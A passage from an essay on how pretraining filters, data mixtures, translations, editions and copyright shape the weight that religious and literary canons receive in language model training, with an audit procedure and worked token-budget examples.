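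To test the idea, Nait Saada and colleagues trained models of 350 million parameters on web text filtered with different reference sets and at different levels of strictness. Stricter filtering generally improved the models' answers to school science questions. But for most reference sets, filtering beyond a certain point made the models worse at predicting the reference texts, sometimes worse than a model trained on unfiltered text. In another experiment, they built a reference set large enough to train on directly. A model trained on that set scored 50.1%, while a model trained on web text filtered with the same set scored 53.8%. They attribute this to the filter discarding bad text, including text that resembles the weaker parts of the reference set.

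An older experiment supports the same conclusion. In *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on different selections from the same corpus. Random selection gave an average of 45.0% on ten tests, and selecting for similarity to books gave 43.8%. They also had a language model judge which of two texts had more educational value. Training only on the top-rated documents lowered the average to 40.2%, but giving higher-rated documents a greater chance of selection raised it to 1.8 points above random selection.

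All of these models are small, and none of the tests measures understanding of philosophy or religion. Still, a developer who adds the *Analects* to a classifier's reference set should not expect the filter to bring in much Confucian thought. Adding Confucian texts directly to the mixture is more reliable.

### Whose writing scores well

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's classifier from its published description and ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Newspapers from larger schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas scored higher. Each effect was modest when the others were held constant. A doubling of local home values went with a one-percentage-point rise in the average score, as did a 17-point rise in the share of adults with degrees. Together, all the school and neighbourhood measures explained 14% of the variation between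 newspapers.

Subject and style mattered more. Among opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by five points, and doubling an article's length raised it by nine. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same, so the scores did not reflect accuracy. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than prize-winning fiction and non-fiction, and lower than amateur fan fiction.

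The results on genre are the most worrying for canonical works. Many scriptures are in verse and address the reader as "you", Plato's dialogues look like plays, and chapters of the *Tao Te Ching* can be very short. If the same preferences apply, a filter of this kind would favour an encyclopedia article about the *Tao Te Ching* over the book itself. Nobody seems to have measured this, and the classifier is from 2020.

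Other filters may treat religious pages well. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) used the descriptions that people post about themselves on their websites to see which kinds of site various filters keep. One filter kept 93% of pages in a topic cluster around the words "god" and "church", and their share of the corpus rose from 1.7% to 1.8%. A much stricter filter kept only 19% of pages about life and yoga, yet their share rose from 2.3% to 3.9% because the filter removed an even larger proportion of the other pages. An auditor therefore needs the overall removal rate as well as the rate for each group. A church's description of itself is also poor evidence of how a filter would treat its scripture.

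Newer filters score several properties of a document separately, which makes some of these preferences visible. Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Value*, added a scale for how closely a page is tied to a particular culture or place. The scale overlapped very little with the twelve properties in the existing scheme. Keeping only "completely universal" pages, most of them reference and educational material, made the models better at mathematics and code but slightly worse on a broad test of knowledge. A developer who looked only at the mathematics scores would have a reason to discard pages about local customs and regional history.

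### Filters for harmful text

Most developers also filter for hate, sex and abuse, which is a different task from scoring quality. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited four such pretraining filters, two word lists and two classifiers. They compared these with three guardrails, which are models that screen prompts and answers once an assistant is in use. They tested all seven on English sentences from Common Crawl, focusing on mentions of gender and regional origin.

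Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the list of sexual vocabulary flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. The figures were 61% for women and 47% for men. Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged.

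The 88.5% is not an error rate for ordinary web text, because the researchers deliberately included extra sentences on which the systems disagreed. The two students also agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The difference between groups is more reliable because it rests on tens of thousands of sentences.

Stranisci and colleagues leave religion to later work, but the fault they describe in the list of sexual vocabulary, that it ignores context, would affect canonical texts too. A list that contained the word "breasts" would remove any page with the fourth chapter of the Song of Songs, along with centuries of Jewish and Christian commentary that quote it. Word-list filters would also most affect the stories of betrayal and violence that some people want models to learn from.

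### Cultural content after pretraining

A pretraining mixture may favour a tradition even though the data in later training stages contain little about it. For *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) had a language model tag 5.6 million items from ten datasets for cultural content, defined broadly enough to include food, holidays and social norms. Four of the datasets represent successive stages of training.

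| Stage | Dataset | Items with cultural content | Same, humanities and arts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | CulturaX | 65% | 88% |
| Instruction examples | Dolci Instruct (Olmo 3) | 12% | 49% |
| Preferences | UltraFeedback | 18% | 36% |
| Reasoning | OpenThoughts | 0.8% | 26% |

The decline is not steady, since the preference data has more cultural content than the instruction data. Most of the drop seems to occur within subjects, although Sahu and colleagues attribute much of it to the growing share of mathematics and code. By their figures, if the instruction data covered subjects in the same proportions as the pretraining sample, about 26% of it would have cultural content, so the change of subjects accounts for roughly 14 of the 53 points lost. Some of the drop within subjects may come from the method, because the tagging model read whole documents from pretraining but only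 the users' prompts from later stages, and a long document has more chances to mention a festival or a saint.

Other choices also affect the 65%. The researchers took 100,000 English documents and 10,000 from each other language, so the figure does not describe a corpus in its natural proportions. They left out documents of more than 5,000 tokens, which excludes nearly every complete book, even one as short as the *Tao Te Ching*. Human annotators often disagreed about what counts as cultural. Their agreement, measured on a scale like kappa, was 0.32 in English and ranged from 0.24 to 0.57 across languages. Noise of this size could perhaps explain the gap between 12% and 18%, but could hardly explain the one between 65% and 0.8%.

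Sahu and colleagues do not know how much cultural knowledge from pretraining a model loses in the later stages, but they tried two remedies on a small model. Further training on only the cultural examples raised its score on a test of social norms by 0.2 points and lowered its mathematics score by five points. Training on all the examples, with labels for culture, place and subject, raised the norms score by eight points compared with training on the same data without labels.

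### Books that models have memorized

When a developer doesn't publish its mixture, what its models can recite gives indirect evidence of it, since a model tends to memorize text it has processed many times. In *Speak, Memory*, Chang and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 passages of English-language fiction with one character's name blanked out. They scored each book by the fraction of 100 passages for which the model supplied the right name. Public-domain works dominated the top scores. Among books still in copyright, 12 of the 20 with the highest GPT-4 scores were science fiction or fantasy, including *Dune* and *The Lord of the Rings*. GPT-4 scored low on the English-language fiction from outside the United States and Britain, and on winners of a prize given by Black American librarians.

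Later studies tried to extract the text itself from models. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper et al., 2025) tested books ranging from *Catch-22* to the hairdressing guide *Great Hair Days*. The amount memorized varied greatly between books and between models, and Meta's Llama models from the third generation onwards had memorized very large parts of some famous books. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering four whole books, including *1984* and the first *Harry Potter*, nearly word for word from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

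Probably nobody at these companies decided to favour *Harry Potter*. The web contains many copies of popular novels and famous scriptures, which has much the same effect as upweighting them. A developer who added extra passes over the King James Bible might therefore be strengthening a preference that already exists. Memorization is an imperfect guide to what a mixture favours, because a model may guess a name from context, and post-training may stop it from reciting a text it has memorized.

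### Auditing an open corpus

An auditor can measure much of this directly when a corpus's developers publish the data and the filters, as Olmo 3's do. The following procedure combines the methods above. It requires a few hundred test works, both famous and obscure, from several traditions, and a control group of ordinary books of similar age and length.

1. Rebuild the mixture table. For each source, record the tokens available, the tokens used, the share and the number of passes, and recalculate every figure. Published tables contain slips. The 22% that Brown and colleagues give for WebText2 implies 3.5 passes, where their table has 2.9. *The Common Pile v0.1* lists a collection of open textbooks at 0.48% of the last phase, but its token count implies 4.8%.

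2. Count the copies of each work. Take about twenty distinctive strings of 8 to 13 words from every work, in the original language and in each major translation, and search for them in the raw corpus, after deduplication and in the final mixture. Keep the strings that turn up everywhere. When Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's data for leaked test questions, they ignored strings found in more than ten documents because most were common cultural phrases or legal boilerplate. Here the common phrases are part of what the auditor is looking for.

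3. Convert the counts into exposures. If a passage has *c*ᵢ copies in source *i*, and the model makes *k*ᵢ passes over that source, the expected number of times the model trains on it is

   exposures = Σ *c*ᵢ*k*ᵢ

Suppose the line about cooking a small fish appears in 400 of Olmo 3's web pages, 20 of its academic papers and 3 of its Wikipedia articles. Training makes 0.55, 0.83 and 0.68 passes over those sources respectively, so the model would train on the line about 239 times without anyone having decided to favour the book.

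4. Run the filters on the works themselves. Cut each work into passages of equal length and compare survival rates by tradition, by genre and against the control group. With 400 passages in each group, a difference between 50% and 60% is clearly more than chance. Test verse separately from prose, because otherwise a filter that dislikes poetry may look like one that dislikes Hinduism.

5. Have people read what the filters removed. At least three readers who know the tradition should judge each passage without knowing the filter's verdict. The sample should be random, so that the result, unlike the 88.5% in the audit of harm filters, is an estimate for the whole corpus.

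6. Repeat the counts for midtraining and post-training data, including the answers as well as the prompts. A tradition may be common in pretraining and almost absent from the examples that shape the assistant.

7. Test what the finished model remembers, using blanked-out names and requests to continue a passage, and compare the results with the exposures. Where the model knows a work much better than the counts predict, the search has probably missed a translation or a large body of quotations. Where it knows a work worse than they predict, the copies may be garbled scans, or post-training may have taught the model not to recite.

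## Choosing the works, editions and translations

An audit shows which works are underrepresented in a mixture. Most of the books ever written are underrepresented in every mixture, so a developer also needs criteria for choosing which ones deserve more weight. Each of the usual criteria favours some works for reasons unrelated to their merit. The developer then has to pick an edition and often a translation, and copyright often determines that choice.

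### Criteria for ranking works

Lasting influence is the usual test of a great book. Robbins applies it by asking who studied a work, whom it influenced and which translations kept it in circulation. *Dream of the Red Chamber*, an eighteenth-century Chinese novel that champions of the Western canon have undervalued, passes. The test favours old works, which have had longer to influence others. It also doesn't distinguish good influence from bad, so the *Malleus Maleficarum*, a fifteenth-century manual for prosecuting witches, would pass easily.

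Citation counts are a way to measure influence, but they partly measure convenience. In *Modeling the Sacred*, Hutchinson (2024) searched the main archive of research papers on language technology for the names of religious texts. The Bible produced at least 1,920 results, the Quran at least 291, the Vedas at least 22 and the "Tao-te Ching" none. Researchers like the Bible because it is free, exists in over 2,000 languages and has numbered verses that line up across translations. Citation counts also miss influence that writers take for granted, as when Blixen's narrator mentions the new Jerusalem without citing Revelation.

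A work's place in teaching reflects the decisions of whoever runs the schools. In 1313 China's Yuan dynasty based its civil service examinations on the philosopher Zhu Xi's interpretation of the Four Books, which include the *Analects* and the *Mencius*. Candidates memorised these books until 1905, and Mencius owes much of his present standing to that policy. But teaching also supplies an order of study, which other criteria lack. *IslamicTurathBench* (Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,465 test questions based on 35 works of Islamic scholarship and follows the tradition's own sequence, from introductory manuals to standard treatises to long commentaries. Contemporary scholars wrote most of the introductory manuals, so a developer who looked only for revered old books would miss most of what a student reads first.

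Experts can weigh considerations that counts leave out, but their list will reflect their training. Three professors chose the 35 works. All six works on jurisprudence come from the Shafi'i school, one of the four main Sunni schools, and none of the 35 is Shia. Gaben and colleagues state that their questions do not cover every school of law. That limit is reasonable for a test, but a developer who upweighted the same list would teach a model one school's rulings as Islamic law.

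The number of adherents can be used to divide space between traditions, but not to choose works within one. This method also leaves no space for philosophies without a membership, such as Kant's, or for extinct schools such as the Stoics.

A tradition's own ranking of its works is the best guide for a developer who wants to represent that tradition accurately, but insiders disagree about the ranking. For example, the Catholic Old Testament has 46 books and the Protestant one has 39. Official rankings also come from the winners of old disputes. Several Gnostic gospels left out of the New Testament survive only because someone buried copies near Nag Hammadi in Egypt.

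The right criterion depends on the purpose. A developer who wants a model to follow literary allusions should look at influence, while one who wants it to answer a believer's question about practice should look at internal rank and teaching.

### The Harvard Classics and the Great Books

Two American publishing projects show how editors apply such criteria under a fixed limit. The first began with a claim by Charles W. Eliot, who led Harvard for forty years, that a five-foot shelf of books could provide a liberal education. A publisher asked him to choose the books, and the 50 volumes of the *Harvard Classics* appeared in 1909 and 1910. Eliot relied on his own judgement, with some help from an English professor. He gave two volumes to excerpts from Confucian, Jewish, Christian, Buddhist, Hindu and Muslim scriptures, and two to Darwin.

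Robert Hutchins and Mortimer Adler used explicit rules to choose the works in their 54-volume *Great Books of the Western World* (1952). A book had to be relevant to present-day concerns, reward repeated reading and bear on at least 25 of 102 "Great Ideas". The editors did not aim for cultural inclusiveness, and they did not have to agree with an author to include a book. The numerical threshold made the selection look more objective than it was, because Adler's team drew the list of ideas from the Western books they were indexing. The list has entries for Angel and Sin but none for karma or ritual, so a Confucian classic on ritual would have scored badly even if the editors had considered Asian works.

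Hutchins and Adler also left out the Bible, on the grounds that most readers already owned one. Developers should apply the same reasoning to any work that already has thousands of copies on the web.

### The dispute over literary canons

Harold Bloom's *The Western Canon* (1994) is the best-known modern defence of canons. Bloom argues that works become canonical through aesthetic power, above all an originality that still feels strange centuries later. He says later writers make the canon by struggling with their predecessors, and schools only ratify the result. His argument gives developers a reason to trust the canon as a guide to literary quality, but no reason to expect it to improve a model's conduct, because he denies that great literature makes its readers better people.

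In *Contingencies of Value* (1988), Barbara Herrnstein Smith argues that a work's value depends on what particular readers need from it, rather than being fixed. When a work suits a powerful community, its members copy, teach and quote it, and the work then helps shape the standards by which the next generation judges it. "Nothing endures like endurance," she writes. Language models could reinforce this cycle, because a developer who asked a model to nominate great works would probably get back the ones that its training data mentioned most.

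The traditional answer is David Hume's, that Homer pleased readers in ancient Athens and still pleased them in eighteenth-century London. Herrnstein Smith can reply that the Londoners had gone to schools built around Homer. Adoption by readers outside the original community is better evidence of a work's value. Scholars in ninth-century Baghdad translated Aristotle into Arabic although no Greek school had power over them, and her argument does not explain well why they began. A developer could therefore give some credit to works that outsiders adopted. But this would favour works that appeal across cultures and, like a count of translations, would miss legal manuals.

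John Guillory's *Cultural Capital* (1993) argues that both sides of the American canon debate misunderstood what they were fighting over. The canon is an imaginary whole that nobody ever reads. Students read syllabuses, and from them gain cultural capital, the knowledge and ways of speaking that mark an educated person. Adding an author from an excluded group to a syllabus does not give that group any power. Guillory also points out that most of the missing authors are missing because they had no chance to learn to write, not because their work was judged and rejected. Part of his argument does not apply to pretraining, since a corpus has room for far more works than a syllabus. His point about literacy does apply, because a developer cannot upweight books that were never written.

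### Rank within a religious canon

Literary critics argue about which books belong in a canon. Religious traditions also rank the texts within their canons, and often the passages within a text.

Muslims draw law and practice from the Quran and from hadith, which are reports of what Muhammad said or did. Each report comes with a chain of the people who passed it on. Scholars check whether each person could have heard the report from the one before, how reliable they all were and whether the report contradicts stronger ones. They grade it as sound, good, weak or forged. Sunnis rank the ninth-century collections of al-Bukhari and Muslim ibn al-Hajjaj highest, and both men set out to include only sound reports. Other respected collections contain reports of various grades, and Shia scholars rely on different collections.

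A developer who gave all hadith books equal weight would make serious mistakes. The twelfth-century scholar Ibn al-Jawzi compiled a book of forgeries to warn people about them. Muslims and non-Muslims still often quote one of these, which tells believers to seek knowledge even as far as China. Weighting sayings by their number of copies would favour this one over many sound reports. Even a sound report may no longer be binding, because a later one can override it. In one report, for example, Muhammad says that he used to forbid visiting graves but now allows it.

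The Talmud records arguments as well as rulings. Its core is the Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from about 200 CE, and the Gemara adds several centuries of debate about it. The standard printed page surrounds both with medieval commentary, including Rashi's and that of later scholars who often disagree with him. The text preserves opinions that lost. The school of Shammai, for example, wanted people to light eight lamps on the first night of Hanukkah and one fewer on each following night. The school of Hillel wanted them to start with one and add another each night, as Jews do today.

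A model trained on such passages would learn both opinions, but it may need the later codes of law to learn what Jews do in practice. The most influential code is the *Shulchan Aruch* of 1565, and printed editions include notes by Moses Isserles on where Ashkenazi custom differs. Giving extra weight only to the oldest texts because they are the most revered would leave out much of the material that explains how to use them. It makes sense to select a text together with the works that grade, explain or apply it.

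### Religion as a rule book

Even a well-ranked canon is open to Keane's objection, reported by Fauria, that treating religion as a source of extractable moral principles favours some traditions and distorts others, especially those whose followers do not see them mainly as systems of ethics. The rule-book picture of religion fits scriptural religions, which he takes to be the Abrahamic ones (Judaism, Christianity and Islam). It also ignores the "messy, practical, ad hoc" ways people live. A Hindu family, for example, may care more about the daily offering at its household shrine than about any passage in the Vedas.

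Two other scholars question the category of religion. Jonathan Z. Smith wrote in 1982 that people have imagined gods throughout history, but only Westerners of the last few centuries have imagined "religion". Tomoko Masuzawa, who wrote *The Invention of World Religions*, says that Buddhists and Hindus did not regard their traditions as clearly bounded until European scholars arrived. The *Sacred Books of the East*, a 50-volume series by one of those European scholars, Max Müller, presents Asian texts as the scriptures of separate religions. Oxford University Press published it between 1879 and 1910, and all 50 volumes are now available as free training data because they are online and out of copyright in the United States.

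The best reply to Keane is that a corpus can contain much more than rules. Pretraining does not require anyone to extract principles, and a developer can include hymns, pilgrims' diaries, ritual manuals and ethnographies alongside scripture. Scriptural religion also extends beyond the Abrahamic faiths. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, gathered 14,934 candidate books for a model of pre-modern Chinese, and 5,291 came from Buddhist and Taoist canons.

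The reply to Smith and Masuzawa is weaker. Many people now call themselves Hindus or Buddhists, so the categories have become real to them whatever their origin. But a developer who assigns shares to religions still has to decide what counts as part of each one, and that decision changes the shares.

### Oral traditions

An unrecorded song supplies no tokens, so weighting cannot add it to the training data. Oral works can be important and complex. Brahmin reciters preserved the Vedas by memory for centuries before anyone wrote them down. In the Ifá tradition of the Yoruba in West Africa, diviners memorise verses under 256 headings. The diviner casts palm nuts to find the heading and recites its verses until the client recognises one that fits the problem. A printed collection preserves the words of some diviners but not the exchange with the client that gives those words their meaning.

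Written records of oral traditions often come from missionaries, colonial officials or anthropologists, who decided what to record and how to translate it. Upweighting their books may strengthen an outsider's account. Hutchinson cites the Kenyan legal scholar Makau Mutua, who describes Indigenous religion as part of dance, storytelling and marriage, much of which never becomes text. Making more recordings is not always appropriate, because a community may have rules about who can hear something and when. Speakers of Kanien'kéha, the Mohawk language, apply their customs concerning the dead even to recordings of the Bible. A developer can pay for transcripts where a community wants them. Elsewhere, documenting the gap is more honest than filling it with a missionary's description.

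### Translations made to win converts

For many smaller languages, religious translations make up a large part of the available text. Hutchinson describes an audit of an early version of MADLAD-400, a web corpus that then covered 498 languages. The auditors found significant amounts of Bible text in 141 of them and of Jehovah's Witnesses material in 37, but reported no such amounts of Quran text in any. Translators of religious texts often hoped to attract new followers, but researchers reuse their translations as ordinary samples of a language. A model that learns a language from these texts may learn its words for "spirit" or "ancestor" mainly in the senses missionaries gave them.

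Hutchinson does not call for a ban. Some Indigenous communities have used Bible translations to keep their languages alive, and the Anindilyakwa people of northern Australia reinterpreted mission Christianity in their own way. Mutua calls the encounter between missionary religions and Indigenous cultures cultural genocide. Hutchinson thinks the term is valid in some cases and perhaps too strong in others. This evidence suggests that developers should not treat a Bible translation as its speakers' own tradition, and should look for other texts in the language before repeating the Bible in the training data.

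English translations of Asian works raise a similar problem. James Legge, who first went to Asia as a missionary, wrote in chapter 4 of his *Tao Te Ching* that the Tao "might appear to have been before God". The Chinese word he translated as "God", *di*, refers to a high god or divine ruler of ancient China, not the God of the Bible. Suzuki and Carus went further and translated "Tao" as "Reason". Repeating either version would teach a model the translator's theology or philosophy along with Laozi's. Using several translations from different periods would reduce the effect.

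### What an edition adds

Training on texts in their original language avoids a translator's choices but still leaves those of an editor. Classical Chinese was written without modern punctuation, and Liu's texts use punctuation added by twentieth-century editors. This punctuation can change the meaning. In the first chapter of the *Tao Te Ching*, moving one comma turns "the nameless is the beginning of heaven and earth" into "nothingness names the beginning of heaven and earth".

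Liu also found modern notes inside old books. One medical classic still contained 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor after cleaning. Automatic conversion from simplified to traditional characters had replaced the word for "says" with the word for "cloud" about 14,000 times, mostly where an author was quoting an ancient classic. In an earlier version of the corpus, a program that guessed when texts were written had dated the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the sixth century because his surname is also the name of a dynasty. Training on a text four times makes such errors worse because it repeats them too.

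New discoveries can make an edition obsolete. In 1973 archaeologists at Mawangdui found silk manuscripts of the *Tao Te Ching* from around 200 BCE in which the two halves of the book are in the opposite order. Legge could not take them into account in his 1891 translation.

### How copyright favours old books and Western libraries

Developers who want to avoid copyright disputes use openly licensed works and books whose copyright has expired. *The Common Pile v0.1* includes over 130,000 books published in the United States before 1929, a similar number of English-language books from the Library of Congress, and English texts from Project Gutenberg. These developers can use Legge's translation of the *Tao Te Ching* but not D. C. Lau's 1963 translation, which many university courses have used.

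*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) contains about two trillion tokens in many languages, but its cultural heritage texts come only from institutions in the United States and the European Union. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) contains 983,004 volumes that Google scanned at Harvard. Both collections contain far more Latin than Arabic or Chinese.

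| Language | Institutional Books, billion tokens | Common Corpus, billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English | 105.9 | 968.8 |
| German | 41.8 | 112.1 |
| French | 33.9 | 275.4 |
| Latin | 7.7 | 36.0 |
| Hebrew | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Chinese | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Arabic | 0.8 | 2.7 |

Common Corpus has about 20 times as many words of Latin as of Arabic. Token counts understate this gap because the corpus's tokenizer splits Arabic words into more pieces. The out-of-copyright books alone have about 90 Latin tokens for every Arabic token.

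The Harvard collection is also concentrated in one period. Among the scanned volumes with a usable date, 89% are from 1820 to 1920. Cargnelutti and colleagues provide cleaned-up text only for English, German, French, Italian and Spanish. According to the Open Source Initiative's *A new paradigm for publishing library collections*, a second version of the software should handle columns and non-Latin alphabets better. Until then, a page of Talmud, with Hebrew commentary wrapped around a central text, is likely to come out worse than a page of Victorian sermons. Projects that train on the collection inherit these limits. The corpus behind *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) takes 97.7% of its tokens from Institutional Books, the Harvard dataset.

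A general web corpus is less skewed toward older translations, because people quote modern ones online. The skew matters most when a developer deliberately adds whole books, which upweighting a canon usually involves.

Some good modern translations are free. *When Do Agents Help?* (2026) lists Bhikkhu Sujato and Bhikkhu Brahmali's English versions of early Buddhist texts, which carry no legal restrictions, and Joshua Kulp's Mishnah, which requires only attribution. But SuttaCentral, the website that publishes the Buddhist translations, asks people not to use its content in datasets for generative AI. The request has no legal force, but a developer who claims to be honouring a tradition would find it awkward to explain why it ignored the tradition's own publishers. Paying for a licence to a modern translation may be better.

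### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a developer reserves one billion training tokens for five religious traditions. The table shows three ways to divide them, in millions of tokens. All the figures are illustrative. The first column uses the 2020 population estimates that Hutchinson reports. The second uses a crude measure of surviving text. It counts the volumes in Harvard's scanned collection in one classical language per tradition: Latin, Arabic, Sanskrit, Chinese and Hebrew. Many of the Latin books concern law or botany, and many of the Chinese ones are not Buddhist.

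| Tradition | By adherents | By surviving text | Equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christianity | 399 | 555 | 200 |
| Islam | 319 | 89 | 200 |
| Hinduism | 194 | 27 | 200 |
| Buddhism | 85 | 165 | 200 |
| Judaism | 2.5 | 165 | 200 |

Judaism's share varies by a factor of 80 depending on how the shares are divided. The Babylonian Talmud has around two million words, or six to seven million tokens at the rate at which Langlais and colleagues' tokenizer splits Hebrew. Dividing by adherents would give Judaism too few tokens for even half a pass over the Talmud. Dividing by surviving text gives Hinduism less than a sixth of Buddhism's share, although Hinduism has more than twice as many followers, because of what one American library happened to collect.

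Each religion's share under equal division depends on how the developer counts traditions, even if the method looks fairer. Masuzawa's point about categories therefore applies directly. If Catholic, Protestant and Orthodox Christianity count separately, as do Sunni and Shia Islam, there are eight traditions with 125 million tokens each. Christianity's total rises from 200 million to 375 million, and Judaism's falls to 125 million.

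Developers can also weight texts by age or type. Liu repeated works from before the Han dynasty (which began in 206 BCE) up to 2.5 times and halved the share of the Buddhist and Taoist canons.

It would be better to start from the works. For each tradition, the developer can list the core texts, the commentaries that rank and explain them, and the manuals that students use. The developer can then set aside enough tokens for these works and divide only the rest of the budget. One pass over the whole Talmud would take less than 1% of the billion tokens, so even a very small tradition can have its main texts included in full.

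## Setting the weights and the number of repetitions

Once a developer has chosen works and editions, it must decide how many times the model will train on them. OpenAI set each source's share of GPT-3's training data by judgement. Developers can now compute these shares from small experiments, but the resulting mixture favours only text that improves scores in those experiments.

### Computing a mixture

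Chen and colleagues built their method, Olmix, for Olmo 3. It has three steps.

1. Train many small models, each on a different mixture. Theirs have 30 million parameters and train on 3 billion tokens each. For *m* domains they recommend at least 3(*m* + 1) models, so 75 models for 24 topics. They draw the mixtures at random around the natural shares.

2. For each test task *i*, fit a formula that predicts the score from the shares:

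   *f*ᵢ(*p*) = *c*ᵢ + exp(Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ*p*ⱼ)

The score, in bits per byte, measures how improbable the right answer is under the model, adjusted for the answer's length, so lower is better. The number *A*ᵢⱼ measures the effect of domain *j* on task *i*, and a lower value means the domain helps more.

3. Find the shares that minimise

   (1/*n*) Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*p*) + *λ* Σⱼ *p*ⱼ ln(*p*ⱼ/*p*⁰ⱼ), with every *p*ⱼ ≤ *kN*ⱼ/*R*

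The first term is the average predicted score over *n* tasks. The second penalizes moving away from the natural shares *p*⁰, with *λ* = 0.05. The final condition is the repetition limit from the opening section, and Chen and colleagues mostly set *k* to 4.

The penalty is there because the predictions are noisy. Without it, the computed mixture had the best predicted score, but models with 1 billion parameters did worse when trained on it. The small models are otherwise a fair guide, since their ranking of mixtures had a correlation of about 0.9 with the larger models' ranking. In a rehearsal of Olmo 3's development with 64 domains, the computed mixture improved the average score by about 12% over the natural mixture.

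### How religion and literature fare

The average covers 52 tasks in mathematics, code and question answering, and half of them are mathematics or code. Religious and literary text gets a share of the training mixture only if it improves results on these 52 tasks. The closest task to a test of such text is the humanities section of MMLU, a large set of exam questions. Its 13 subjects, which include philosophy and world religions, together count as one task. If they count equally, each makes up 1/676 of the average.

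The table gives some of the shares from the rehearsal, which assumed a run of 1 trillion tokens. Olmo 3's final mixture used different shares, though it also moved strongly towards science and software. The last column comes from a less compute-intensive version of the method, which reuses parts of earlier mixtures.

| Source | Natural share | Full method | Cheaper method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages on religion | 4.4% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
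| Web pages on literature | 5.8% | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| Web pages on history and geography | 2.6% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| Web pages on politics | 9.8% | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Web pages on science, mathematics and technology | 6.8% | 7.7% | 8.9% |
| Separate collection of mathematical web pages | 0.5% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| Python code | 0.3% | 7.2% | 5.3% |

The mathematical collection gets the maximum share that four passes allow, as does Python under the full method. Religion loses more than half its share. Academic PDFs on religion lose even more, falling from 0.4% to 0.1% under the full method and to below 0.01% under the one that uses less compute. Literature does fairly well, but when Chen and colleagues relaxed the repetition limit, it lost share and software development gained it. This suggests that literature did well partly because better-scoring sources were too small to take a larger share under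 the limit.

It would be a mistake to read these numbers as evidence that religious text harms a model. The two methods improved the average score by almost the same amount, 12.2% and 12.0%, yet one gives history and geography three times the share that the other does. The tests barely constrain such shares. The formula for the best mixture supports this. Where the repetition limit does not bind, the solution satisfies

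*p*ⱼ ∝ *p*⁰ⱼ exp(−*g*ⱼ/*λ*)

where *g*ⱼ is the change in the average score per unit of share added to domain *j*. Under the full method religion ends at 0.41 times its natural share and history at 1.10 times, so their values of *g* differ by 0.05 × ln(1.10/0.41), or about 0.049. Moving a whole percentage point of training from history to religion would therefore worsen the predicted average by about 0.0005 bits per byte. By comparison, drawing the small models' mixtures around a poor starting point instead of the natural shares cost 0.03. A developer who wants more religious text can have it at almost no cost on these tests.

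One way to give a canon more weight is to change the tests used to choose the mixture. Olmo 3's developers found that emphasising mathematics, code or question answering in the tests produced mixtures suited to each. Adding questions on the Talmud or on Buddhist logic should likewise raise the value of text that helps answer them. Estimating a canon's value directly with Olmix would be difficult. A canon of 500 million tokens makes up about 0.008% of a 6-trillion-token pool. When Chen and colleagues mixed topics, they set any share below 5% to zero in the small runs, so the canon would be missing from nearly all of them. Even without that rule, a 3-billion-token run would include only 250,000 tokens of the canon, a quarter of the length of the Bible. The formula would therefore be fitted with almost no information about the canon's effect.

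A more practical method is to fix the canon's share by hand and compute the others. If the canon gets a share *s*, every other share is multiplied by (1 − *s*). Chen and colleagues do the same when a new source arrives late, treating the existing mixture as a single block. They also prove, under their formula's assumptions, that the best proportions within the block shift little when the new source's share is small. A canon with a fraction of a percent of the mixture would therefore not require recomputing the proportions of the other sources.

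### More passes for higher-scoring pages

Olmix sets a share for each topic but does not choose among the pages within it. Olmo 3's developers added a step called quality-aware upsampling to do this. They sorted the web pages in each of 24 topics by a quality classifier's score and divided each topic into 20 equal bands. A curve then sets the number of passes for each band, from zero for the worst to at most seven for the best. The area under the curve is the topic's average number of passes, which has to match the share the topic received. In one example, they discard the lowest 40% of pages and use the top 5% seven times. In their tests, quality-aware upsampling worked better than keeping the best pages and using each once.

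The curve can concentrate training heavily on a small share of pages. Suppose a topic averages 0.55 passes, as Olmo 3's web text did overall, and the top twentieth of its pages gets seven. Those pages contribute 0.05 × 7 = 0.35 of the 0.55 passes, or 64% of the topic's training.

Since each topic has its own curve, a page of scripture is compared only with pages on the same topic. But the classifier's examples of good pages came mainly from chatbot conversations and simple explanations on Reddit, so a beginner's guide to karma might well get seven passes while a page of the Upanishads gets none. A developer can avoid this by taking the chosen works out of the web pool and setting their number of passes directly.

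### A canon of 500 million tokens

A canon of this size would hold about 500 works the length of the Bible. The table applies the formula *p* = *kN*/*R* to a pretraining run of 6 trillion tokens and a midtraining run of 100 billion, both close in size to Olmo 3's.

| Passes | Tokens used | Share of pretraining | Share if all in midtraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 billion | 0.008% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 2 billion | 0.03% | 2% |
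| 7 | 3.5 billion | 0.06% | 3.5% |
| 20 | 10 billion | 0.17% | 10% |
| 120 | 60 billion | 1% | 60% |

Even with twenty passes, the canon makes up only one token in 600. Raising its share to 1% would take 120 passes, or 20 passes over a canon six times as large (3 billion tokens).

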